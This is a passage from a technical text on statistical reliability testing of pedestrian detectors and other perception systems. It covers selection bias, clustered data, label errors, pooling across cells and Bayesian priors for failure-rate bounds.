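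The correction can make a detector fail a strict limit that it meets at every distance in a bin. Suppose a detector's miss rate rises steadily from 0.2% at the near end of the bin to 0.8% at the far end. The average is 0.5% and δ is 0.6 points, so the corrected bound stays at about 1.1% or more, however many images the team tests, and the detector fails a 1% limit. Splitting the bin in half lowers δ to 0.3 points, and the corrected bound for the far half can then approach 0.95%.

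The correction covers only variation with distance. At each distance, the curve still averages over clothing, weather and everything else, and the limit U/s applies to these differences as before. The correction also disappears if the detector makes no mistakes in the test, because the fitted curve is then flat at a detection rate of 100% and δ is zero. The bound after 299 images without a miss then remains 1%, and it applies to the far end of the bin only if the miss rate is the same at all distances. A team that needs a limit for the far end can draw 299 images there.

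## Test inputs that are not independent random draws

The bounds so far assume that a team draws its inputs at random from the cell's operational distribution and independently of each other. Test teams rarely do either. They film where filming is easy, generate scenes with a simulator or an image generator, and take hundreds of frames from a single drive. Non-random selection shifts the measured failure rate by an amount that a larger sample does not reduce. Dependence between inputs does not shift the rate on average, but the sample gives less information than the same number of independent inputs would.

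### When more data make a wrong bound tighter

Suppose 90% of the pedestrians in the cell "night" are on lit roads, where the detector misses 0.1% of them, and 10% are on unlit roads, where it misses 5%. The cell's true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. The team films mostly in towns, so 99% of its images show lit roads. In that mix, the detector misses only 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%.

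| Images | Average number of misses | Typical 95% upper bound | Chance that the bound is below the true 0.59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.99% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.47% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.23% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 149 | 0.17% | over 99% |

With 300 images, the bound cannot fall below the miss rate in real traffic, because even a sample without a miss gives 0.99%. As the team adds images, the bound approaches 0.149%, which is the correct miss rate for the team's mix of roads but a quarter of the rate in real traffic. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, attributes this paradox to error bars that include sampling error but not selection error.

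### The error as a product of three factors

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this error. Suppose the cell contains N equally common images, of which n are in the test set, and let f = n/N. Write R = 1 for an image in the test set and R = 0 for any other, and F = 1 if the detector fails on it. The observed failure rate is the average of R × F over all N images, divided by f. Subtracting the true rate θ leaves the covariance of R and F, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, here √(f(1 − f)) and √(θ(1 − θ)), so

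$$\hat\theta-\theta = r\cdot\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\cdot\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The first factor, r, is the correlation between being selected and failing. The second depends only on the share of the cell that the team tested, and the third depends on how much the outcome varies. The formula holds for every sample, random or not, because it only rewrites the difference on the left.

If the night cell has a billion images and the team tests 100,000, the second factor is 100 and the third is 0.077. The error of −0.441 percentage points then corresponds to r = −0.0006. This is roughly 20 times the typical size of r in a random sample, which is about 1/√N, or 0.00003. The 100,000 images therefore estimate the failure rate only about as accurately as 300 random ones would, and a million images with the same mix would be no more accurate.

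Meng's example is a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, where he estimates r at about −0.005 for people's statements that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that r, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, give about as much accuracy as a random sample of 400. The formula also predicts that, for a given r, the error relative to the usual error bars grows with the population. In the survey data, the usual 95% intervals missed Trump's actual share by more, on average, in states with more voters.

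### How far the objection to test sets reaches

Goldman and Tsotsos apply this formula to image test sets. They conclude that such sets have little statistical foundation, that larger ones will not help, and that evaluators should instead examine how a network reaches its decisions. Their proof assumes the worst case, in which nothing is known about how the images were selected. The largest possible error is then the standard deviation of the outcome, which can be as high as 50 percentage points, whatever the sample size. The error reaches 50 points when the network fails on half of all images and the test set contains none of them. The bound is correct, and a team that knows nothing about how its images were selected cannot rule out an error that large.

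Goldman and Tsotsos's second calculation is weaker. They assume a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists consider small, and a test set that contains half of all possible images. Such a test set is as precise as a random sample of 100 images. They infer that a test needs at least half the population, or 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> images out of 10<sup>20</sup>, to get within five points of the true accuracy. But a correlation of 0.1 cannot occur in a small test set. For a billion images out of 10<sup>20</sup>, it would imply an error of 1.6 million percentage points. By their own limit, the correlation for a set of that size cannot exceed 0.000003.

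The way inputs are selected can still affect test results. Goldman and Tsotsos cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets than on the original ones, even though the collectors had followed the same procedure. They also compare data sets to quota samples in opinion polling, where the pollster fixes how many people of each kind to interview and the interviewer picks whoever is available. A team that needs 299 images of "night and rain" and takes the first 299 it finds has drawn a quota sample. Neyman found that a non-random sample of Italian towns gave poor results for the characteristics nobody had controlled.

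Whether a test set can support an error estimate therefore depends on what the team knows about how the inputs were selected. Random sampling, reweighting and sensitivity analysis each require a different kind of knowledge.

#### Random draws from recorded traffic

Goldman and Tsotsos accept that some domains allow a random sample. If X-rays change little from year to year, all the X-rays a hospital took in one year can serve as a random sample for that hospital. Using them for other hospitals also requires assuming that those hospitals' X-rays are similar. They see such cases as exceptions. Similarly, a car maker whose fleet records continuously can pick random moments from the log. That sample represents future traffic to the extent that next year's roads, drivers and cameras resemble this year's.

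The selection of test images must not exclude the detector's failures. Many systems save a recording only after hard braking or when the driver takes over, and these moments are not typical. Using the detector under test to find the images with pedestrians would be worse, because every pedestrian it misses would drop out and its measured failure rate would be zero. Using a different network reduces the problem but does not remove it. If that network overlooks 2% of pedestrians and the detector misses the same ones, the test cannot reveal those failures. People therefore have to search random frames. If one frame in 50 shows a pedestrian, finding 299 such frames means searching about 15,000, which takes about 42 hours at ten seconds a frame.

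#### Reweighting by finer attributes

The team in the night example can correct its estimate if it has recorded whether each road was lit. Of its 100,000 images, 99,000 are from lit roads, with about 99 misses, and 1,000 are from unlit roads, with about 50 misses. Weighting the two miss rates by their real shares, as in the stratified estimator, gives 0.59%. The standard error is 0.07 percentage points, the same as for about 12,000 random images, because most of the estimate comes from the 1,000 unlit images.

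Statisticians call this post-stratification when the groups are formed after sampling. It corrects only for the recorded attributes. If the unlit images all come from a straight, tidy test road where the detector misses only 2%, the weighted estimate is 0.29%, half the true rate. Goldman and Tsotsos say the method requires that the recorded attributes fully determine an image's chance of selection, that every image have some chance of selection, and that a separate, trustworthy source supply the weights. They consider the last condition the hardest to meet for images, because nobody has a census of all street scenes. Random frames from a fleet log can supply the weights instead.

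#### Sensitivity analysis

A team can also ask how strong the selection would have to be to overturn its claim. Suppose a passing image was at most G times as likely to enter the test set as a failing one. If U is the upper bound from the test, then

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\le G\cdot\frac{U}{1-U},$$

so for small rates the true rate is at most about G × U. With U = 0.171% from the 100,000 images, the bound is 0.34% for G = 2, 0.68% for G = 4 and 1.7% for G = 10. A claim that the failure rate is below 1% survives until G reaches 5.9.

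G cannot be calculated from the test results, but known facts about how the images were collected can limit it. Lit roads are 1.1 times as common in the team's images as in traffic, and unlit roads are a tenth as common. If the choice of roads was the only distortion, G is at most 1.1/0.1 = 11, and the bound is 1.9%. This bound is much looser than the reweighted result, but it does not require lighting labels for individual images.

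| Data for the night cell | 95% upper bound | Assumption about selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 images, 99% lit, uncorrected | 0.17% | Selection has nothing to do with failure |
| Same images, reweighted by lighting | 0.76% | Random within lit and within unlit roads; weights known |
| Same images, sensitivity analysis with G = 4 | 0.68% | Failing images at most four times less likely to enter |
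| 10,000 random images with 59 misses | 0.73% | The log represents future traffic |

The first bound is the only false one in the table, and it is also the lowest.

### What a combinatorial test suite represents

A combinatorial suite fills each cell by design. The evenly filled set of 4,800 images for ten attributes has 300 images in each pairwise cell, and the 300 in "night and rain" are spread evenly over the values of the other eight attributes. Real pedestrians are not spread evenly over these values, so the suite measures the failure rate on an artificial mix.

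The measured miss rate can be too high or too low. The earlier detector misses 3% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 0.1% of the others, and its true miss rate is 0.39% on summer nights and 1.84% on winter nights. Dark clothing is one of four values, so it makes up 25% of the suite, and the measured rate is 0.83% on average. That is too high for summer and too low for winter, when the detector would appear to meet a 1% limit that its true rate far exceeds.

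An even sample can be reweighted to match real shares, but this greatly increases the variance when many attributes vary. Suppose the four values of each of the eight free attributes have real shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the attributes are unrelated. If the miss rate is about the same throughout, weighting by one attribute multiplies the variance by 4 × (0.6<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup>) = 1.68. Weighting by all eight multiplies it by 1.68<sup>8</sup>, or about 63. The 300 images then give an estimate about as precise as five random ones would.

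Choosing the combinations by their real frequencies from the start is more efficient. In the pedestrian experiment by Wiesbrock and Großmann, selecting combinations evenly did not reproduce the developer's accuracy of 95.5%, but most of the discrepancy disappeared once the sample matched the separate share of each attribute value. Taking these shares from the data set itself or from public statistics and the experimenters' own experience made little difference. Modelling how the attributes depend on each other brought the result closer still. This supports using rough frequencies to estimate an accuracy of about 95%, but it is weaker evidence for using them with a limit of 0.1%, where a wrong share for one rare combination can outweigh everything else.

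Frequencies also matter within a cell. Wiesbrock first samples a class, such as "short" for a section of railway track, and then draws the exact length uniformly from the range of that class. This adds the assumption that real lengths are spread evenly across the range. If a class covers pedestrians 30 to 60 metres away and most real ones are near 60, a uniform draw includes too many close pedestrians and makes the test too easy.

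### Simulated and generated images

Simulators and image generators can produce images for any cell, but a failure on a generated image may be caused by the generator rather than the network. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, measured how often this happens. They start with a requirement such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate". They then collect the training images that meet the condition, adapt a text-to-image model to them, generate 1,000 new images and check the network's output on each.

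Across 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and road scenes, classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images met the condition. For the ten cases in which the tested networks failed most often, the researchers also inspected 30 failing images per case. They judged all of these images realistic, but some did not meet the condition. They estimated that false alarms made up as much as 11.5% of all tests in a case.

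One requirement was that the car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. The driving network failed on 11.3% of the generated images, but all 30 that the researchers inspected showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so not accelerating was correct. They then removed the training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead and adapted the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new images produced a failure, and it did not meet the condition either. The measured failure rate fell from 11.3% to 0.1% because the generator had changed.

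The experiments do not show whether a network fails equally often on generated and real images. The digit classifier had an error rate of 0.5% on the standard test images, but for most requirements it failed about 3% of the time on generated digits with unusual shapes, such as very thick or very slanted ones. Some of this gap may come from the shapes and some from the generator. Separating the two would require tests on real digits of the same shapes, which Mozumder and colleagues do not report. For the road scenes, even the original images came from a simulator, and all 10,885 showed the same virtual town.

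A generator trained on a data set also reproduces any bias in how the data were selected. Mozumder and colleagues count it as a success that their generated images had a very similar mix of features to the training images. If the training images mainly show lit roads, the generated ones will too, unless the request specifies the lighting.

A team can calibrate a generator by testing the detector on real and generated images from the same cell. To estimate the ratio of the two failure rates within a factor of two at 95% confidence, it needs about 16 failures in each set. If the detector fails on 0.5% of real images, getting that many failures takes 3,200 real images. A direct test against a 1% limit takes fewer, since this detector has an 82% chance of passing with 1,941. Calibration is therefore useful only if the ratio also holds in cells too rare to fill with real images, and the team has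 no data from those cells to check this.

### Many frames from few drives

Suppose a team has 300 frames of pedestrians in "night and rain", 30 from each of ten drives, and the detector misses none. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. But frames from one drive share the same street, rain and dirty lens, and often the same pedestrian, so if the detector fails on one, it will probably fail on others.

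Survey statisticians call such a group a cluster. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same drive. When failures are rare, ρ is almost equal to the probability that the second frame fails given that the first one has. The number of failures among m frames has the variance mθ(1 − θ) from the single frames plus m(m − 1)ρθ(1 − θ) from the pairs. Compared with independent frames, the variance is therefore larger by the design effect,

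$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which the team can put into the zero-failure formula.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect for 30 frames per drive | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after 300 frames without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 14% |
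| 1 | 30 | 10 | 26% |

The design effect describes the variance, so using it for a sample without failures is an approximation. For ρ = 0.5, the least favourable case is one in which most drives have no failures and the detector misses more than half the frames in the rest. The exact bound is then 15%, compared with 14% from the design effect.

The last row needs no value of ρ. It treats each drive as one input, which fails if the detector misses a pedestrian in any of its frames. If all drives contribute the same number of frames, the failure rate per frame cannot exceed the share of drives with at least one failure. If none of ten drives fails, the upper bound on that share is 26%.

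Extra frames from the same drive add little, because a drive never counts as more than 1/ρ independent frames. With ρ = 0.5, five frames count as 1.7 and 30 as 1.9. To get the error bound below 1%, the team would need 155 drives of 30 frames each, or 299 drives with one frame each. By the same formula, the 350,000 boxes of the Caltech benchmark, about 150 per pedestrian, would count as about 4,600 independent ones at ρ = 0.5.

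#### Why a clean test cannot reveal the correlation

To estimate ρ, the team has to see how often a second frame from the same drive fails when the first one does. If no frame fails, every value of ρ from 0 to 1 is compatible with the data. High values fit slightly better, because a detector whose failures are concentrated in a few drives is more likely to produce a sample with no failures. A single drive with failures helps little, because any estimate then depends on how long the detector happened to fail in that drive.

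The team can take a correlation value from elsewhere, such as an older version of the detector or a harder cell with more failures. It can also measure how strongly the detector's confidence varies from drive to drive. If the confidence follows a normal distribution, rare failures are less correlated than the confidence values, so using the confidence correlation errs on the safe side. But the lowest confidence values may behave differently from the rest. Counting whole drives is the only option that does not depend on a guess.

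Even drives may not be independent. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists successive laser scans, similar urban surroundings, and passing the same place in opposite directions as forms of repetition in driving data. Ten drives along one road on one rainy evening resemble a single long drive. The unit counted has to be large enough that the shared conditions differ between units, which may mean counting days or towns instead of drives.

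### Perception errors that come in groups

Errors of sensors such as lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar cluster in the same way. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to causes on two time scales. A poorly reflecting object, a gust of rain or a low sun causes errors in successive measurements for a few seconds. Weather changes the overall error rate for minutes or hours.

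A single wrong measurement is usually harmless, because driver-assistance systems react only to information that persists. Berk and colleagues therefore count runs of at least two errors, at least three, and so on. The rate of runs with at least three errors equals the rate of runs with at least two, multiplied by the probability that a run of two continues. Suppose a sensor measures every 0.05 seconds and begins a run of errors ten times an hour. If each error in a run has a 50% chance of being followed by another, runs of three or more occur 2.5 times an hour. If errors were independent, such runs would occur about twice in ten million hours.

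Long runs are rare and far apart, so their number in a long test follows the Poisson distribution almost exactly. A team can then apply the rule of three to runs instead of measurements. For a target of 10<sup>−7</sup> errors per hour, the team needs 30 million hours without an error. Berk and colleagues get 19.2 million because they use a Jeffreys prior, which is less strict after a test with no errors.

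Dependence between sensors has a larger effect. In their calculated example, three identical sensors each make 10<sup>−7</sup> errors per hour, and the system errs when at least two err in the same measurement. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation between two sensors' errors.

| Correlation between sensors | System errors per hour | Test hours per sensor for a system target of 10<sup>−7</sup> |
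|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 40 |
| 0.00001 | 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | fewer than 5,900 |
| 1 | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 19.2 million |

If the sensors are independent, a second one errs in the same 0.05 seconds as the first with a probability of about 10<sup>−12</sup>. A correlation of 0.00001 raises that probability to about one in 100,000, which makes the system's error rate about seven million times higher.

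These correlations are assumptions, and Berk and colleagues expect that proving a low correlation would take additional testing. The system errs when two sensors err together, so a team that counts joint errors is counting system errors. Showing that they occur less than once in ten million hours takes the same 30 million hours of testing that the redundant sensors were meant to avoid. In the freight train design of Peleska and colleagues, if one obstacle in 1,000 makes all six channels fail at once, the joint miss rate is at least 0.1%, about 64,000 times the rate for independent channels.

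*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds it reasonable to assume independence for isolated conditions, such as a camera blinded by the sun while the radar still measures distance. The assumption can fail when a software fault delays or freezes the data before the system combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that a camera tracker's position and velocity errors are correlated, and requires the safety calculation to model such shared influences.

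Errors can also depend on the traffic situation. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) estimates the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a crash, treating the two as independent. For German highways, it finds that the perception error rate must be below 10<sup>−5</sup> to keep collisions to one in a million hours. If one situation in ten is dangerous and all the errors happen in those situations, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. On a wet road, for example, heavy spray hides the car in front, and braking distances are longer.

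### Wrong labels

A test counts a failure when the detector's output disagrees with the label, the answer that a person or a reference system has recorded as correct. Suppose wrong labels turn a share a of the correct detections into apparent misses and hide a share b of the real misses. The measured rate is then

$$\theta_{\text{measured}}=(1-b)\,\theta+a\,(1-\theta).$$

For a perfect detector, θ is zero and the measured failure rate is a, so wrong labels keep the measured rate from falling below a. If a = 0.1%, a perfect detector passes a 2,995-image test without a miss only 5% of the time, the same as a detector tested with correct labels whose true failure rate is at the 0.1% limit. Correcting for this takes little work, because the team only has to recheck the few images on which the detector seems to have failed.

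Small inaccuracies can have the same effect. Suppose a distant pedestrian is 16 pixels wide, the detector's box is two pixels too far left, and the labeller's box is four pixels too far right. The detector's box has an intersection over union of 0.78 with the true outline but only 10/22 = 0.45 with the label. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the test records a miss.

Hidden misses are more dangerous because nothing draws attention to them. If the labeller and the detector both overlook a person in a dark coat, the detector's miss counts as a correct result or never enters the cell. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) point out in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that reference data are generally uncertain and imprecise too. If the reference is a second camera and low sun blinds both, both will wrongly show an empty road.

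The safe correction is to subtract the label error rate from the limit, as Kläs and colleagues do. If 0.1% of labels may be wrong, no number of test images can support a limit of 0.1% or less. To show at 95% confidence that the label error rate is below 0.1%, the team also has to recheck 2,995 random labels by a more reliable method and find no errors. A zero-failure test for a 0.1% limit takes the same number of images.

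### Wrong attributes

An image with a wrong attribute value ends up in the wrong cell. Mozumder and colleagues looked at ten faces that human labellers had marked as having glasses and wavy hair but that their classifiers had rejected. One had no glasses and four had no wavy hair. The error rate in the whole data set is probably much lower, because they picked only faces where the classifiers disagreed with the labels. Some attributes are also hard to judge near the boundary between two values. They note that people can hardly tell whether a car is 9.5 or 10.5 metres away.

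Even a low rate of labelling errors can mean that most of a rare cell's sample doesn't belong there. Suppose a cell holds 0.1% of all images, and labellers wrongly assign 1% of the other images to it. Only about 100 of every 1,100 images with that cell's label belong there. A sample of 300 then contains about 27 that belong, and if none of the 300 fails, the bound on the failure rate for images that belong in the cell is 10.5% instead of 1%. In a cell that holds a quarter of all images, the same error rate would affect only about 3% of the sample.

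Rechecking the attributes of the 300 images removes those that don't belong in the cell, but it does not recover images that labellers wrongly put in other cells. If labellers mark a rainy night scene as "dry" whenever it is too dark to see the rain, the hardest images are missing from "night and rain" before the test begins.

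## Ways to reach a bound with fewer tests

The bounds so far use only test results from the cell itself. A team that cannot find 299 images for a rare cell can add other information, such as results from similar cells, beliefs about the design, or automatic tests around images it already has. Each of these replaces some random draws with an assumption, and the bound may be wrong if the assumption is. A team can also save tests by stopping as soon as the results allow. This needs no such assumption, but it requires a different calculation.

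### Pooling results across cells

A hierarchical model treats the failure rates of all cells as draws from one common distribution. For pass or fail results, the usual version is the beta-binomial model. The common distribution is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which the team estimates from the failure counts of all cells. A cell with k failures among n inputs then gets the estimate

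$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The formula adds *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes to the cell's own results, so the estimate lies between the cell's observed failure rate and the average of all cells, *a*/(*a* + *b*). The fewer inputs the cell has, the closer its estimate is to that average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

Suppose the well-tested cells of the pedestrian detector suggest a = 2 and b = 398, an average miss rate of 0.5%. The table shows the model's output for three possible results in "night and rain".

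| Images | Misses | Observed rate | Pooled estimate | 95% bound from the cell alone | Pooled 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 2.95% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The data from the other cells have the same effect on the upper limit as 399 images with one miss. A single-cell plan that allows one miss needs 473 images for a 1% limit, so "night and rain" needs only the remaining 74, with no misses, instead of the usual 299.

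The added assumption is that "night and rain" is a typical member of the collection. The 95% confidence now holds on average over cells drawn from the common distribution, not for each cell separately. A cell with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 48% chance of producing no misses in 74 images. If the true rate is 4%, as the second and third rows suggest, the pooled limit is too low even after 1,000 images.

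A regression replaces the single average with a prediction from the cell's attribute values. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) applies one to a system that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. The data had 5,000 cases in 32 groups defined by race, age and gender, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 cases. The regression has a term for each attribute value and a term for each full combination. A penalty pulls these terms towards zero unless the data support them. As the penalty increases from zero, the estimates move from each group's own observed rate towards a single rate for all groups.

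The pooled estimates were much more accurate than separate ones, especially in small groups. Their 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. A 20% reduction means that about 36% fewer inputs are needed for the same interval width. A rival Bayesian model gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true values far too often. Herlihy and colleagues measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, as an average over all groups, so it could still be poor in one of them.

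Reductions in sample size can be much larger when the model fits the data. In *More with Less*, Tam (2026) cut the sample for a simulated labour-force survey from 91,308 people to 18,262 and still met the precision targets in more than 95% of 1,000 repetitions. But the simulated population came from the same type of model that the analysis fitted, which is the most favourable case. Even there, the estimate from one sample was 1.4% for a region whose true unemployment rate was 1.8%, because the model had pulled the estimate for this unusual region towards those of the others.

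### A cell that is bad only in combination

A regression without combination terms assumes that each attribute changes the failure rate by the same factor regardless of the other attributes. Suppose a team has 10,000 images from each of three cells and none from "night and rain".

| Cell | Misses in 10,000 images | Observed rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Night, dry | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
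| Day, rain | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Night, rain | no images | | 4% |

The miss rate is 0.1% in dry daylight, and night and rain each double it, so the regression predicts 0.1% × 2 × 2 = 0.4% for the empty "night and rain" cell. The 95% upper limit on that prediction is about 0.8%, below the allowed maximum of 1%. The true rate is 4%, because headlights reflect off the road when it is both dark and wet. Testing the other three cells more makes the error harder to notice. With 100,000 images in each, the upper limit falls to 0.5%.

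Statisticians call such an effect an interaction. Herlihy and colleagues use goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a model with extra terms fits significantly better than one without them. These tests need data from the cells concerned. They found no detectable differences between groups in the system's false negative rate, and attributed this to small samples rather than to equal treatment of the groups.

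A few direct tests are a better safeguard. If the miss rate in "night and rain" is 4%, a random sample of 74 images, the number the pooled model requires, contains at least one miss 95% of the time. These tests would therefore usually reveal the problem in this cell, provided that the team does not discount the miss because of results in other cells.

### Predicting three-way cells from pairs

Interactions are also the main difficulty in predicting results for untested combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) predicts a network's accuracy under three or four simultaneous image changes from tests with one or two. The changes include blur, zoom and contrast, each at one of six severity levels, where zero means no change. A test with two changes sets all others to zero, whereas a pairwise cell leaves the other attributes free.

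Three kinds of change give 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 combinations. The method has three steps.

1. It runs the 91 combinations in which at most two changes are active. Each run applies the combination to a labelled set of test inputs and records which ones the network gets right.
2. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged, on these individual results.
3. The forest predicts the accuracy for each of the other 125 combinations.

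If the changes acted independently, a network with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy under three separate changes would have 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50% accuracy under all three. The forest can also learn which pairs of changes lower accuracy more or less than this multiplication predicts.

Arif and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions, and ran every combination to learn the true accuracy. The error of the aggregate predictions was under 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the network. Leaving out the three-change combinations cuts the runs by 58%, and stopping each test early accounts for the rest of the reduction. With four kinds of change, only 171 of 1,296 combinations need running.

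These savings are in computing time, because the method reuses the same labelled inputs for every combination. A team that has to film and label new images for each cell would get a proportional saving only if a similar prediction worked for real conditions.

The average error is not a confidence bound for any one cell. The forest could predict a failure rate of 0.5% for all 125 untested combinations, be exactly right for 124 of them, and be 50 percentage points too low for the last. The average error would then be only 0.4 points, although the network would fail about half the time in one cell. More than 90% of the actual errors across the 216 combinations were within 10 points, but this count includes the 91 combinations that the forest had learned from. If all the larger errors were among the other 125, up to 17% of those could be off by more than 10 points. The prediction for the region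 where all three changes were severe was off by up to 10.9 points. Errors of this size are acceptable for finding weak spots but far too large for checking a 1% limit.

A team could bound the share of bad predictions by testing some of them. If it tests 59 combinations chosen at random from a large untested set and every prediction is close enough, it can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the predictions in the set are bad. This does not identify which cells have the bad predictions.

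The method assumes that pairs of changes reveal most of what happens in larger combinations. A detector may handle fog with low sun, fog with a white coat, and low sun with a white coat, and still miss a pedestrian when all three occur together. Arif and colleagues warn that the method can misjudge such cases and recommend spending a small part of the budget on tests with three changes. They describe the result as an empirical summary, not a certificate.

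### Beliefs held before the test

A team may have reasons to trust a detector before testing it, such as a good record of earlier versions or a simple monitor that backs up the network. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but few people can justify a complete prior distribution. If the test finds no failures, any details they invent to complete the prior can determine the result.

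Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only the probability g that the failure rate is at or below an ambitious goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate. The method then uses the prior that meets both conditions and gives the lowest probability, after the test, that the failure rate is at most p.

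If the test finds no failures, this worst prior has just two possible rates. It puts the probability g on the goal ε itself, because a detector at the goal is the least likely of the good ones to pass. It puts the rest just above the limit p, because such a detector is the most likely of the bad ones to pass. After n inputs without a failure, the probability that the detector meets the limit is at least

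$$\frac{g\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{g\,(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-g)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose a team is 90% sure that its detector misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians in "night and rain", and wants to show that the miss rate is below 1%. A detector that misses 0.1% has a 92% chance of missing none in 83 images, and one that misses 1% has a 43% chance. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043, so a test of 83 images without a miss raises the team's confidence in the lower rate from 90% to 95%. Without the prior, the test would need 299 images.

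The method can also require more images than an ordinary test. A team that is only 50% sure before the test needs 326 images, and the two methods require the same number when the team is about 56% sure. A team that was already 95% sure would need no images.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to deaths caused by automated cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is 10% sure, the car needs 476 million.

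A single failure greatly increases the number of tests this method requires. The worst prior then moves the good case to the floor, where failures hardly ever happen, so the failure is strong evidence against the detector. If the floor in the pedestrian example is one miss in a million, a team with the 90% belief needs 992 images after one miss, compared with 473 in the ordinary plan. The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the goal. If the team's only belief concerns a rate of 0.1%, no number of successful tests can establish 0.05%.

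Evidence from one version of a system can support claims about the next in the same way. Zhao and colleagues suppose that version A has driven the 69 million miles and that the assessor assigns some probability to version B being no worse than A.

| Belief that B is no worse than A | Further miles for B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Evidence from the earlier detector therefore counts for little toward a retrained one unless the team is almost certain that retraining did no harm. The calculation for B does not include a separate belief that B meets the ambitious goal, so 80% confidence leads to a longer test than A needed.

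All these savings depend on g. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved sound. Such a record is easier to imagine for a simple emergency-stop function than for a neural network in one cell. They also warn that a prior chosen as the worst case for one claim can be too optimistic for another, such as a claim about the average failure rate.

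### Replacing random tests with robustness estimates

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, tried to reduce the number of labels needed instead. They divided the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. One labelled image then supplies the label for its whole cell, so a computer can test any number of small variations of the image without more human labelling. The share of variations that the network gets wrong estimates the cell's failure rate. The overall rate is the average of these estimates, weighted by each cell's estimated frequency in use, as in any stratified estimate.

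Their first example classifies points in a square, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells. The network misclassified 1.8% of the test points, but the model's estimated failure rate was 0.49%, with almost the same upper bound. In two similar examples, the test errors were 8% and 0.79%, and the estimates were 0.83% and 0.52%. If the test points represent real use, as the method assumes, these estimates are too low.

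A likely cause is how the method labels cells that contain no labelled point. It gives each one the label that the network itself predicts most often there, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell counts as right. The published bounds are also suspiciously tight. They equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance, which would raise the first bound to about 0.9%. Alternatively, the table may list standard deviations under the wrong heading.

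Real images have too many dimensions to divide the whole input space into cells. For handwritten digits and small photographs, Zhao and colleagues compressed the images first and tested only the most frequent cells. Their estimates were 3.7% and 23%, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%, and they gave no upper bounds. The open problems they list include how to estimate the frequency of images, how to label empty cells, and how inputs vary inside a cell. The last two directly affect a pedestrian detector, because slightly altering an image's pixels does not produce a different pedestrian on another street.

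Xingyu Zhao, the lead author, later co-wrote a method that kept the weighting by use but dropped the tiny cells. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups tasks into domains such as law and coding, and divides these into subdomains such as Python and C++. Results in Python influence the estimate for C++ but not for law. The method starts from a set of priors instead of one and reports the range of resulting estimates, so the reader can see how much they depend on prior belief. It still assumes that tasks are independent and follow the stated profile of use.

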